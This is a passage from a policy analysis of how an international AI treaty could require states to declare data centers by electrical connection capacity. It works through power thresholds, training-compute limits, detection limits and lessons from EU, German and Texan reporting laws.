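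- **Several tenants.** A landlord may hold the connection while other companies own the chips. At Stargate Frontier in Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building the campus, VoltaGrid will supply the power and OpenAI will use it. The declaration should therefore name every tenant with more than a few megawatts, as well as the holder of the connection.
- **A cryptocurrency mine that turns to AI.** Some companies already work in both businesses. Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, describes the company Mara as both a bitcoin miner and a developer of very large data centers. An owner who converted a mine would have to replace its machines, because bitcoin miners use chips that can't train AI models, but could keep the same connection. Under an all-load duty the mine would already be on the list, and the owner would have to report the change of use before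 installing the new machines.
- **A military base.** A base may contain housing, workshops, radar and a data center behind one fence. The state could declare it as a single site, with its total capacity but no description of individual buildings. Scher and colleagues concede that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities, so a treaty that exempted bases would leave a gap where other methods are weakest.

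### Sites that generate their own power

A duty that covered only grid connections would miss some of the largest new data centers. In November 2026, data centers in Texas had permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas generation, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Stargate Frontier alone has a permit for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. The 26 gigawatts is more than four times the large load that ERCOT observed operating on its grid in April, though a permit does not guarantee that a plant will be built.

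Data centers with their own power plants fell outside Abbott's pause because they don't need ERCOT's permission to connect. Texas Energy Report says sites with no grid connection generally stay outside ERCOT's process too, though they may have to register with the state regulator.

A data center can also take electricity directly from a neighboring power plant, without going through the grid. McEntush writes that CyrusOne has approval to do this with a 760-megawatt campus next to a gas plant at Freestone. A declaration that gave just the campus's grid connection might show only a small fraction of its actual supply.

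The treaty could avoid these gaps by counting everything that can power a site. The wording might be:

1. Each Party shall declare every site whose supply capacity equals or exceeds the threshold, whatever the purpose of the site.
2. Supply capacity means the most power that the site could receive at one time from all sources together, including the public network, generators on the site, and any power plant or other site that supplies it directly.
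3. For the public network, the figure is the most that any contract, permit or official decision allows the site to draw, including planned later stages, whether or not the site uses it.
4. Buildings within five kilometers of each other form one site if they have the same owner, operator or main tenant, or if they share a dedicated substation, a private power line or a private data link.
5. Each Party shall also report the number and total capacity of sites that fall below the threshold but exceed one quarter of it.

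The five kilometers and the one quarter are only illustrations. Paragraph 4 would sometimes join two unrelated factories with the same owner, but this would only add an extra entry to the list. Paragraph 5 is modeled on the Additional Protocol's national totals for small stores of uranium. Its totals wouldn't identify any site, but a sudden rise in the number of connections just below the threshold would give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

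The words "at one time" in paragraph 2 would exclude backup generators that can only take over when the grid fails. Many data centers have enough diesel generators to replace their whole grid supply, so counting both would double the apparent size of the site. The declaration should still list these generators, because an engineer could rewire them to run alongside the grid. Senate Bill 6 similarly requires applicants to disclose backup generation that could serve at least half of their demand.

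### A model declaration

Suppose the threshold is 100 megawatts and a developer plans a 120-megawatt campus called Larkfield, with two grid connections, of 60 and 30 megawatts, and 30 megawatts of gas turbines. The grid connections total only 90 megawatts, but the campus is declarable because paragraph 2 adds the turbines' capacity to that total. Everything in this example is invented.

| Field | Entry in the first declaration |
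|---|---|
| Site | Larkfield campus, with a map and the coordinates of its boundary |
| Declared use | Data center |
| Holder of the connections | Larkfield Land Company |
| Controlling owner | Northmere Holdings |
| Tenants above 5 MW | Tenant A, 70 MW of computing equipment; Tenant B, 30 MW |
| Grid connections | North, 60 MW; south, 30 MW; both from Eastmoor substation |
| Own generation | Gas turbines, 30 MW, able to run alongside the grid |
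| Backup, not counted | Diesel generators, 90 MW, able to run only when the grid fails |
| **Total supply capacity** | **120 MW** |
| Power planned for computing equipment | 100 MW, with 20 MW for cooling and other uses |
| Capacity energized so far | None |
| Highest measured draw | None |
| Entry in the chip register | None; first chips expected in October 2028 |
| Documents that inspectors may ask to see | Connection agreements, grid study, permit for the turbines |

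| Event | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The developer signs both connection agreements | 12 March 2027 | First declaration by 11 April 2027, within 30 days |
| The grid operator energizes the north connection | 1 September 2028 | Update by 1 October 2028, within 30 days |
| The south connection and the turbines start | 15 January 2029 | Update by 14 February 2029, within 30 days |
| The year ends | 31 December | Highest measured draw from each source by 31 March |
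| A new tenant moves into Tenant B's halls | 1 June 2030 | Notice by 2 April 2030, 60 days beforehand |

Sites that already existed when the treaty took effect would need a separate deadline. It could be 120 days, as for the chip register that Scher and colleagues propose. This first round would matter a great deal, because *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that most existing computing capacity would enter any control system through initial declarations.

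The state would also have to report any change in planned capacity. These changes can be large. VoltaGrid's first permit at Stargate Frontier was for 709 megawatts, and its replacement allows more than three times as much.

The state would depend on companies for much of this information, and they don't always provide it. By June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a Texas survey about their resource use, according to McEntush. In August Abbott threatened to deny a grid connection to projects that failed to comply with the new audit. By early November, 93% of companies had answered ERCOT's information requests, Kern reports. The threat probably helped, although the two sets of questions were different and nobody has published a check of the answers. A national authority could use the same threat to collect treaty declarations, but it would not work on a site that never needed the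 grid.

### Trade secrets and sabotage

Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep a planned connection secret. They often use code names while they look for land, because sellers would charge a famous buyer more. McEntush describes how commissioners in Hood County, Texas, had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing who was behind it. If it leaked, a declaration made within 30 days of signing could also show competitors how much computing capacity a company expected to have in two or three years.

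The risk of sabotage is harder to deal with, partly because an AI treaty might itself authorize attacks. Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft allows states to take "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These should be a last resort, but they include cyber operations, military strikes on AI hardware and the disabling of facilities that directly enable AI development. A substation that feeds a data center could arguably count as such a facility. A state that declared where its data centers connect to the grid might help another state choose targets.

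Scher and colleagues claim that electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence. This is plausible, because a utility's record of a smelter's power use does not expose a secret source. But a complete national list of sites, owners, tenants and substations reveals much more than a figure for one building.

Some of the information is already public. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centers that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. An attacker would learn little about where those sites are from a declaration, but could learn a lot about the others.

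The inspectorate could reduce the danger by giving different people access to different parts of the declaration:

- The public would see the number of declared sites in each country and their total capacity, divided by type of use.
- Other member governments would see each site's region, its use and its capacity to the nearest 50 megawatts. A developer could appear under a code name for up to a year while it bought land.
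- A small group of inspectorate staff would see the full declaration, including the developer's real name.
- Wiring diagrams and tenants' contracts would stay with the national authority, which would show them to inspectors on request.

Similarly, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, planned to publish the results of its community-impact survey only in aggregate and keep individual companies' answers confidential, according to KERA News.

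Tiers of access would probably satisfy most companies, but they would do less to satisfy governments. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to insist on checking each other through their own analysis. Neither could do that with only rounded figures and regions, so each would probably demand the other's full declarations. Their data centers would then have some protection from criminals, competitors and smaller states, but very little from the rival most capable of attacking them.

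## Which power threshold would serve

The Larkfield example in the previous section assumed a threshold of 100 megawatts, but 10 or 1 might work better. The right figure depends on what the treaty limits. If the treaty bans training runs above a certain number of FLOP, the threshold should be low enough that a site just under the threshold would need an impractically long time to complete a banned run. Working this out requires converting chips to megawatts and megawatts to training time.

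### From chips to megawatts

The size of the connection that an AI data center needs is roughly:

connection power = number of chips × power per chip × PUE ÷ share of capacity used

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power its server uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data center's total power draw divided by the draw of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and electrical losses add 20%. The last term allows for headroom, since an owner who expects hot days, equipment failures or later expansion will ask for more power than the site normally draws.

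The table assumes a PUE of 1.2 and a site that uses 80% of its connection. Both are plausible for a modern data center, but sites vary.

| H100s | Chips alone | At 1 kW per chip | With servers | Whole site | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 1 MW | 1.3 MW | 1.6 MW | 2 MW |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 10 MW | 13 MW | 15.6 MW | 19.5 MW |
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 100 MW | 130 MW | 156 MW | 195 MW |

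Some papers count about 1 kilowatt per chip. *How to Catch a GPU*, for example, gives 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. The Nvidia data sheet it cites is for a complete server and implies nearly 13 megawatts, so the paper's figure is presumably rounded down. The figure also leaves out cooling and headroom, so it is about half the connection a developer would probably request.

A low estimate of the power needed per chip is the cautious choice for setting a threshold. The treaty's drafters need to know how many chips someone could fit into a site just below the threshold, and they should assume that this person leaves no headroom. Each H100 then needs about 1.56 kilowatts, so a 10-megawatt site could hold about 6,400 of them, or 10,000 at 1 kilowatt each. The real maximum is probably between the two, because data sheets give the most a server can draw and a training run usually draws less.

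### From megawatts to training time

Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits in their draft. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^24 operations in 1.2 days, while 1,000 would take 11.7 days and 100 would take 117 days. At the same rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 3.2 years to reach 10^27.

A 10-megawatt threshold can therefore support a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but it can't by itself support a limit of 10^24. An undeclared site just below the threshold would need more than three years to exceed the higher limit even with 10,000 H100s, and five years with 6,400. With either number of chips, it would exceed the lower limit within two days.

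A three-year training run would also make little sense. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a developer who waited two years before starting would need only a ninth of the operations and would finish before one who started immediately.

A developer could get around this in two ways. It could divide the work among several undeclared sites, which a power threshold can't prevent, or it could start from an existing model. The *Appendixes* to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* count the computing that went into the original model toward the total for any later version. If someone obtained a model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations, another 10^26 would bring it to the 10^27 limit, and 10,000 H100s could do that in about four months.

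The main proposals set very different limits:

- Besides their limit of 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the agreement. A version of the treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same limits. *Taking control* (2023) had already recommended a cap of 10^24, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT.
- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite. *How to Catch a GPU* lists it as their own limit, and since Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, that is probably what they meant.
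- Aguirre would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require developers to register runs above 10^25.
- *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) also bans training above 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, and requires a license from 10^25. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes the same licensing threshold for national regulators.

Suppose the treaty should catch any site that could reach the limit within a year. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, and with no headroom, the site would need:

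| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.05 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 50 MW |

Electrical connections are useful for enforcing only the highest of these limits. A treaty with a limit of 10^25 would require tracking every site that draws half a megawatt, and many ordinary commercial buildings draw that much.

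Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster can calculate, in operations per second. These limits convert to megawatts more directly because they don't depend on how long the machines run. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, *A Narrow Path* sets a maximum of 10^19 operations per second, which is about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 16 megawatts. Aguirre's maximum for running a model, 10^20, is about 160 megawatts. He would also apply closer checks to clusters above 10^18, or 1.6 megawatts, and ControlAI would require licenses for data centers above 10^17, or 0.16 megawatts. A power threshold could help with the two maximums, but the two lower limits require a chip register.

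### Newer chips and a review clause

A threshold fixed in megawatts allows more computing each time chips improve. *Compute at Scale* (2023), a study of the data center industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, gives the example of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with around 13,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a power capacity of about 10 megawatts. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so Leonardo has the computing capacity of roughly 4,100 H100s. A site with the same power capacity could hold 6,400 H100s.

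The B200, which Nvidia's customers were installing in large numbers by 2025, goes further. Nvidia's data sheets give a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and 14.3 kilowatts for one with eight B200s, which performs 2.25 times as many 8-bit operations. With a PUE of 1.2 and no headroom, a 10-megawatt site could hold about 4,700 B200s, equal to 10,500 H100s. It would reach 10^27 FLOP in three years, while the same site filled with H100s would need five. (By coincidence, 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent is about right for B200s, though too low for H100s themselves.)

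To allow no more computing than before, the treaty would have to lower its threshold from 10 megawatts to about 6 when B200s replaced H100s. The two chips came out roughly two years apart. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, the computing allowed under a fixed threshold would double about every three years.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year, the treaty has to lower its FLOP limit at the same rate to keep banning the same capabilities, and the megawatt threshold has to fall with it. Together with more efficient chips, this would reduce a 10-megawatt threshold to about 2.6 megawatts after one year and 0.7 after two. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the operations needed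 by a factor of 7.2. They want to restrict AI research partly to prevent such algorithmic progress.

The treaty would therefore need a quick way to change the threshold. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits and the size of a covered chip cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China could block that approval. The parties also hold a review conference every three years, though according to the draft, AI may advance too fast for that schedule. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe.

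Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise limits regularly. They suggest the panel could run a broad set of tests on new models and lower the limit when a model matched an earlier one's results with less computing. They admit that the details need more research and that the limit would need a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

If changing the threshold requires consensus, it gets weaker whenever governments fail to agree. The treaty could avoid this by setting the threshold by formula, such as the electrical power needed to match the computing power of 10,000 H100s using the most efficient AI chip on general sale. The inspectorate could publish the result in megawatts every January, and the threshold would then fall automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. Owners of newly covered sites might get 120 days to declare them, the same as owners of existing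 sites get when the treaty takes effect.

This kind of formula would correct only for better chips. Deciding how far algorithms have improved takes judgment, so the treaty would still need something like the panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest.

### How many sites each threshold would catch

The earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide comes from *Compute at Scale*. Pilz and Heim estimated that there are about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts (with a range of 110 to 225) and about 400 between 10 and 100 megawatts (225 to 1,100). Adding the low ends and the high ends gives the full range, and adding the central estimates gives about 540, which is much closer to the bottom of that range than to the top. They also estimated that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and expected to have missed many smaller corporate data centers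 and some in China.

They gave no figures for 1, 20 or 75 megawatts. If the number of data centers falls smoothly as size increases, as Scher and colleagues assume for AI clusters, there were about 3,300 above 1 megawatt in 2023, 360 above 20 megawatts and 170 above 75 megawatts. These are rough interpolations, and the numbers are certainly higher now.

Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips gives a more recent upper bound on the number of AI data centers above 10 megawatts. If each chip needed 1.6 to 2.1 kilowatts, as H100s and B200s do with cooling included, the chips would draw 32,000 to 43,000 megawatts, enough to fill 3,200 to 4,300 sites of 10 megawatts each. The real number must be far lower, because many of these chips are in much larger data centers. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts. If it used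 only B200s, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 FLOP in under two weeks.

A duty to declare all loads above the threshold, whatever their use, would also cover cryptocurrency mines and other industry. The US Energy Information Administration lists 137 cryptocurrency sites with an average capacity of 75 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt threshold would probably cover most of them. A 100-megawatt threshold could cover at most 102, because the sites' combined capacity is 10,275 megawatts, and the actual number is probably much lower.

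Nobody seems to have published a worldwide count of other industrial connections above 10 megawatts. Industry uses around 40% of the world's electricity, or roughly a million megawatts on average. If a third of that went to sites that draw an average of 40 megawatts, there would be more than 8,000 of them. The true number could easily be half or twice that, but it is probably several times the number of data centers. Most of these sites change little from year to year, so declaring them would be a burden mainly in the first round.

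A threshold of 1 megawatt would make the list much longer and less useful. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, sites with a steady demand of about that size include large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. Most countries would have to declare far more of these than data centers.

### Where power monitoring stops working

A threshold also has to be high enough that inspectors have some chance of noticing when a site is missing from the list. Scher and colleagues give power monitoring no mark for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer. Satellites and aircraft still get a partial mark at 1,000, while mandatory reporting and supply chain tracking get at least a partial mark down to 16. These ratings are considered judgments and don't come from a test.

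*How to Catch a GPU* explains in more detail why smaller data centers are harder to detect. According to the paper, a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably have large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Its computer hall might cover only 2,000 square meters, and few buildings of that size have such equipment. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents would probably use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

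Power records also become less informative as facilities get smaller. A utility would notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but couldn't tell from its size whether it came from an AI data center, a paper mill or a chip factory. A 1-megawatt load could come from many more kinds of facility. Koopmanschap and his co-author, Otto Barten, conclude that most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents can still be detected, mainly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

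The evidence for that figure is thin, because it comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers. The program found every data center in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it can't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The analysis also doesn't show how many smelters and warehouses the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

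The program's results are also in megawatts, and the figure of 10,000 chips comes from converting them at 1 kilowatt per chip, which is too low for H100s. The visible signs depend on heat, so more computing can escape notice as chips become more efficient.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out hidden facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the largest would be difficult. They try to set an upper bound from Epoch AI's records, which trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. But a million H100s in one place would need about 1,560 megawatts, far more than Colossus 2, so the bound doesn't rule out much.

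A duty to declare connections could still be useful for sites too small for outsiders to find on their own. A utility knows the capacity of a 5-megawatt connection as well as that of a 50-megawatt one, so a government acting in good faith could report both. However, if a government left the smaller one off its list, satellites would be unlikely to reveal the omission. At 10 megawatts or more, the inspectorate would have some chance of discovering an omission without the government's help.

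### Two thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate thresholds for declaring a chemical plant and for inspecting it. The convention sorts the chemicals that concern it into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and their closest relatives, under much stricter rules. For the other two schedules, and for a group of unlisted chemicals, these are the annual quantities above which a state must declare a plant and inspectors may visit it routinely:

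| Chemicals | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Most Schedule 2 chemicals, mainly weapons ingredients with limited commercial use | 1 metric ton | 10 metric tons |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons |
| Unlisted organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons |

For a few especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals, both thresholds are lower. The convention also limits each state to 20 routine inspections a year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants combined, however many plants it has. Any member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, even at a place that no state has declared.

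A treaty on electrical connections could use the same structure, with a short declaration for every site above the lower threshold and routine inspections only above the higher one. But it shouldn't copy the convention's gap between the two thresholds. The convention's inspection thresholds are seven to ten times its declaration thresholds, so if states declared sites from 10 megawatts, routine inspections would start at 70 to 100 megawatts. The next table shows why this is a problem, assuming that a site just below each threshold holds as many B200s as it can power.

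| Threshold | Capacity just below it, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Data centers above it in 2023 (rough) | What else would be on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 11 days | 30 years | 3,300 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores and most industry |
| 10 MW | 10,500 | 27 hours | 3 years | 540 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large campuses |
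| 20 MW | 21,000 | 13 hours | 18 months | 360 | Heavy industry and many cryptocurrency mines |
| 75 MW | 79,000 | Under 4 hours | 5 months | 170 | Large smelters, steelworks and the bigger mines |
| 100 MW | 105,000 | Under 3 hours | Under 4 months | 140 | The same, but fewer of them |

If the threshold were 75 megawatts, as in Texas's Senate Bill 6, a site just below it could exceed a limit of 10^27 operations in five months without ever qualifying for a routine inspection. That threshold may suit a grid operator, which mainly wants to know which loads could strain the network. It is too high for an AI treaty with a 10^27 limit, whether it is used to require declarations or inspections.

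Lowering the declaration threshold to 1 megawatt would achieve little. Thousands more data centers and a great many hospitals and supermarkets would have to declare their connections, but a site just below the threshold could still reach 10^25 FLOP in under four months and 10^24 FLOP in 11 days. A treaty with either compute limit would have to rely on its chip register for smaller sites.

The best thresholds for a limit of 10^27 are probably 10 megawatts for declaration and 20 megawatts for routine inspection. A site that escaped routine inspection would need at least 18 months to break the limit. The inspectorate could visit every data center above 20 megawatts and a random sample of the factories and mines. It should also be free to visit any declared site between 10 and 20 megawatts when something in the declaration doesn't make sense. Both thresholds would have to fall as chips improved.

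For a limit of 10^24, declaring sites from 10 megawatts would still make sense as a check on the chip register. The inspection threshold would matter less, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would already put every data center with more than 16 H100-equivalents under continuous monitoring. Routine inspections based on power would be needed only at sites whose operators say they are not data centers.

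## What existing reporting laws have achieved

The European Union, Germany and Texas already make companies report large data centers or large electrical connections, but nobody has tried an international duty to declare connections. The US government has tried to survey one group of big electricity users and has proposed a common process for connecting them.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who reports | Who sees site data | Sanction |
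|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU reporting scheme, from 2024 | Data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment | Operators | The European Commission; each member state for its own sites | Left to member states |
| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, 2023 | Data centers with a connection of at least 300 kW | Operators | German authorities; the Commission | Fines of up to €100,000 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6, 2025 | New loads of at least 75 MW, in any industry | Applicants for a connection | The utility, ERCOT and the state regulator | No connection |
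| US federal proposal, October 2025 | New loads above 20 MW on the interstate transmission network | Applicants for a connection | The transmission operator | Loss of deposits or of a place in the queue |
| US cryptocurrency survey, 2024 | Commercial miners the government had identified | Mining companies | The US Energy Information Administration | Fines of more than $10,000 a day |

### What European operators report

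The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023 to make data centers disclose their energy use. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* sets the detailed rules. The 500-kilowatt reporting threshold applies to the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, excluding cooling. Operators don't have to report the size of their grid connection.

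Operators report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, the same timetable as for updates under the Additional Protocol. They give the owner's name, the municipality, the date the site opened, its floor area, and the energy used by the whole site and by its computing equipment. They must measure energy from backup generators separately and keep a record of their meters for at least ten years.

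Some of these rules would cause trouble in an AI treaty. If a site's installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average, so the operator of a site that doubled from 20 to 40 megawatts in July would report 30. On a campus with several operators, each files separately for its own data centers, and no single entry gives the total. Nobody has to report a site before it opens. A rating scheme that the Commission proposed in September 2026 would let developers submit projections for unfinished sites but would not require them to, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026).

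### Reports from about a third of sites

The first results are in the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared. By June 2025, nine months after the first deadline, the database had usable reports from 770 data centers, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. Six member states had no usable data, and five more had reports from only one or two sites.

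| Country | Estimated data centers | Reports | Share | Reports from sites above 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| **Whole EU** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** | **55** |

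Germany accounts for well over a third of the reports. Without it, the share for the rest of the EU falls to 25%.

The true compliance rate is unknown because the European Commission had no source for the number of sites above the reporting threshold of 500 kilowatts. The 35% often quoted as the rate relies on an estimate of 2,199 data centers, drawn largely from a commercial directory that data centers join voluntarily and supplemented by industry associations and other sources. The estimate therefore misses some sites and probably includes others that are too small to have to report. About 600 of the 770 reports came from sites above the threshold. If all 2,199 data centers were above it, the compliance rate would be about 28%, and if only half were, it would be 55%. For Germany, the same assessment elsewhere cites a different directory with 529 data centers, which would cut the share reporting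 there from 73% to 63%.

No member state could supply a full count of its data centers. An AI inspectorate would face the same problem, since it can't work out what share of a country's sites have been declared without another way to count them. A duty to declare large electrical connections might work better, because grid operators keep a file on every large customer whether or not the customer reports anything.

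### Why reports were missing

Some of the reasons were practical. The scheme was new, and many operators filed late or had trouble uploading data for several sites at once. Germany and the Netherlands missed the original deadline for passing on their data, and Ireland struggled to set up a system to collect its own. A treaty's first round of declarations would probably face similar delays, especially if states had only 120 days.

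Another difficulty is that the operator filing the report may not have the information. More than half of the data centers that reported were colocation sites, where a landlord provides space, power and cooling and the tenants own the servers. The landlord may not know how much power the tenants' machines use, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it does know. For this reason, the regulation let such operators report on only part of their floor area for the first two years. Declaring connection capacity avoids most of the problem because the landlord usually signed the contract for it. But the model declaration for Larkfield also included a field for each tenant's share of the power, and the European experience suggests that this field would often be left blank.

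Large technology companies also withheld information on purpose. Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?* reports, citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, that 104 of 160 Dutch data centers submitted data, but 27 of these left crucial fields blank. American companies owned 24 of the 27. Google cited business confidentiality, and Microsoft said its reporting met the requirements. The responsible Dutch agency confirmed that companies could leave out commercially sensitive figures in the first year. From 2025 they had to provide these figures but could mark them as sensitive. According to NRC, the government had no legal means of demanding the real figures.

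These gaps matter because the Dutch reports seem to describe large sites worst, and a treaty would be concerned mainly with large sites. Of the 85 Dutch sites in the EU database, 31 did not give their installed power, and only one reported more than 10 megawatts. Dutch data centers used more than 5,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 570 megawatts, according to national statistics cited by Techzine. The 53 smaller sites that gave their size could have used at most about half of that, even if each was at the top of its size class, ran at full power all year and needed another 30% for cooling. The rest went to the one large site, to sites that didn't give their size, or to sites that filed nothing.

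Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told NRC that the Dutch grid operators TenneT and Liander could supply the figures if the government asked, but that the political will was lacking. If she is right, the information was available from the start, and the scheme relied on the wrong organization for it.

### Errors in the reports that arrived

The European Commission judged 76.8% of the participating sites to be reliable. Only 68.7% passed its separate test of operating hours, which is hard to reconcile with the higher figure. The test divides a site's annual energy use by its installed power to calculate how many hours it would have run at full capacity. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result means that the energy figure or the power figure is wrong, or that they measure different things. The test flagged 183 sites, typically with fewer than 50 hours or more than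 8,760.

The averages also suggest errors. The average site reported 17 megawatts of installed computing equipment but used only enough energy, including cooling, for a steady draw of 2.3 megawatts. The median site's figures are far more plausible, at about 1.3 megawatts installed and 0.9 used. One mistake could explain most of the gap between average capacity and average use. If the operator of a single 10-megawatt site entered its capacity in watts instead of kilowatts, the EU average for capacity would rise by almost 14 megawatts.

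One of the checks would have missed this, because it required only that the kilowatts installed not exceed the kilowatt-hours used in a year, and a busy 10-megawatt site uses tens of millions of kilowatt-hours. The test on operating hours would have caught it. The Commission is planning automatic warnings when operators enter implausible figures, and an AI inspectorate could copy these cheaply. They would help with typing errors but not with deliberate lies, because anyone who invents a capacity can also invent a matching energy figure.

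### Germany's connection threshold

Germany's law is the closest existing equivalent to the treaty duty. Its threshold is based on a data center's nominal connection power, the amount of electricity its connection is designed to supply. The law counts only non-redundant capacity, so a backup cable doesn't double the figure. The treaty wording suggested earlier would treat backup generators similarly.

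The evidence doesn't show that the connection threshold caused Germany's high reporting rate, because Germany also had a national register and fines. Its lower threshold also brought in small sites that other countries didn't ask about, and 57 of the German reports came from data centers between 100 and 500 kilowatts. The EU database sorted all sites by installed power, including German ones, so it can't be used to test whether operators report connection capacity more accurately than installed power.

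German operators also have a reason to stay off the register. Under the same law, existing data centers must bring their power usage effectiveness down to 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030, and a report gives the authorities the figures they need to enforce this. An AI treaty would give operators a stronger reason not to report, since those who declared a data center could expect inspections and limits on what they train there.

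### Secrecy and the complaint against it

Only the Commission can see the European data for every site. Member states can see the data for sites on their own territory, and the public sees only national and EU totals.

In its first draft, in December 2023, the Commission already planned to publish the data only in aggregate. *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope then each proposed the same article, which classified all information about individual sites as confidential so that nobody could get it through a freedom of information request either. The final regulation included the article almost word for word. The Commission says confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would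 stop reporting if it published their data, even though the law required them to report.

This bargain did not produce complete reporting. According to *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026), by the data center research firm Uptime Institute, worries about confidentiality also compromised the second round, in 2025. Operators may have doubted that the promise of secrecy would last. The Netherlands published more than other countries. Even there, only 44 of 186 data centers above 500 kilowatts had public figures for electricity use, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, which summarizes an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

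The secrecy has now led to a legal dispute. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner's team that the blanket confidentiality rule may violate the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) announced on 30 September 2026 that the newsroom was taking the matter to that committee. The Commission's proposed rating scheme would publish a label for each site, the first by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels would give efficiency ratios but not how much electricity and water a site uses.

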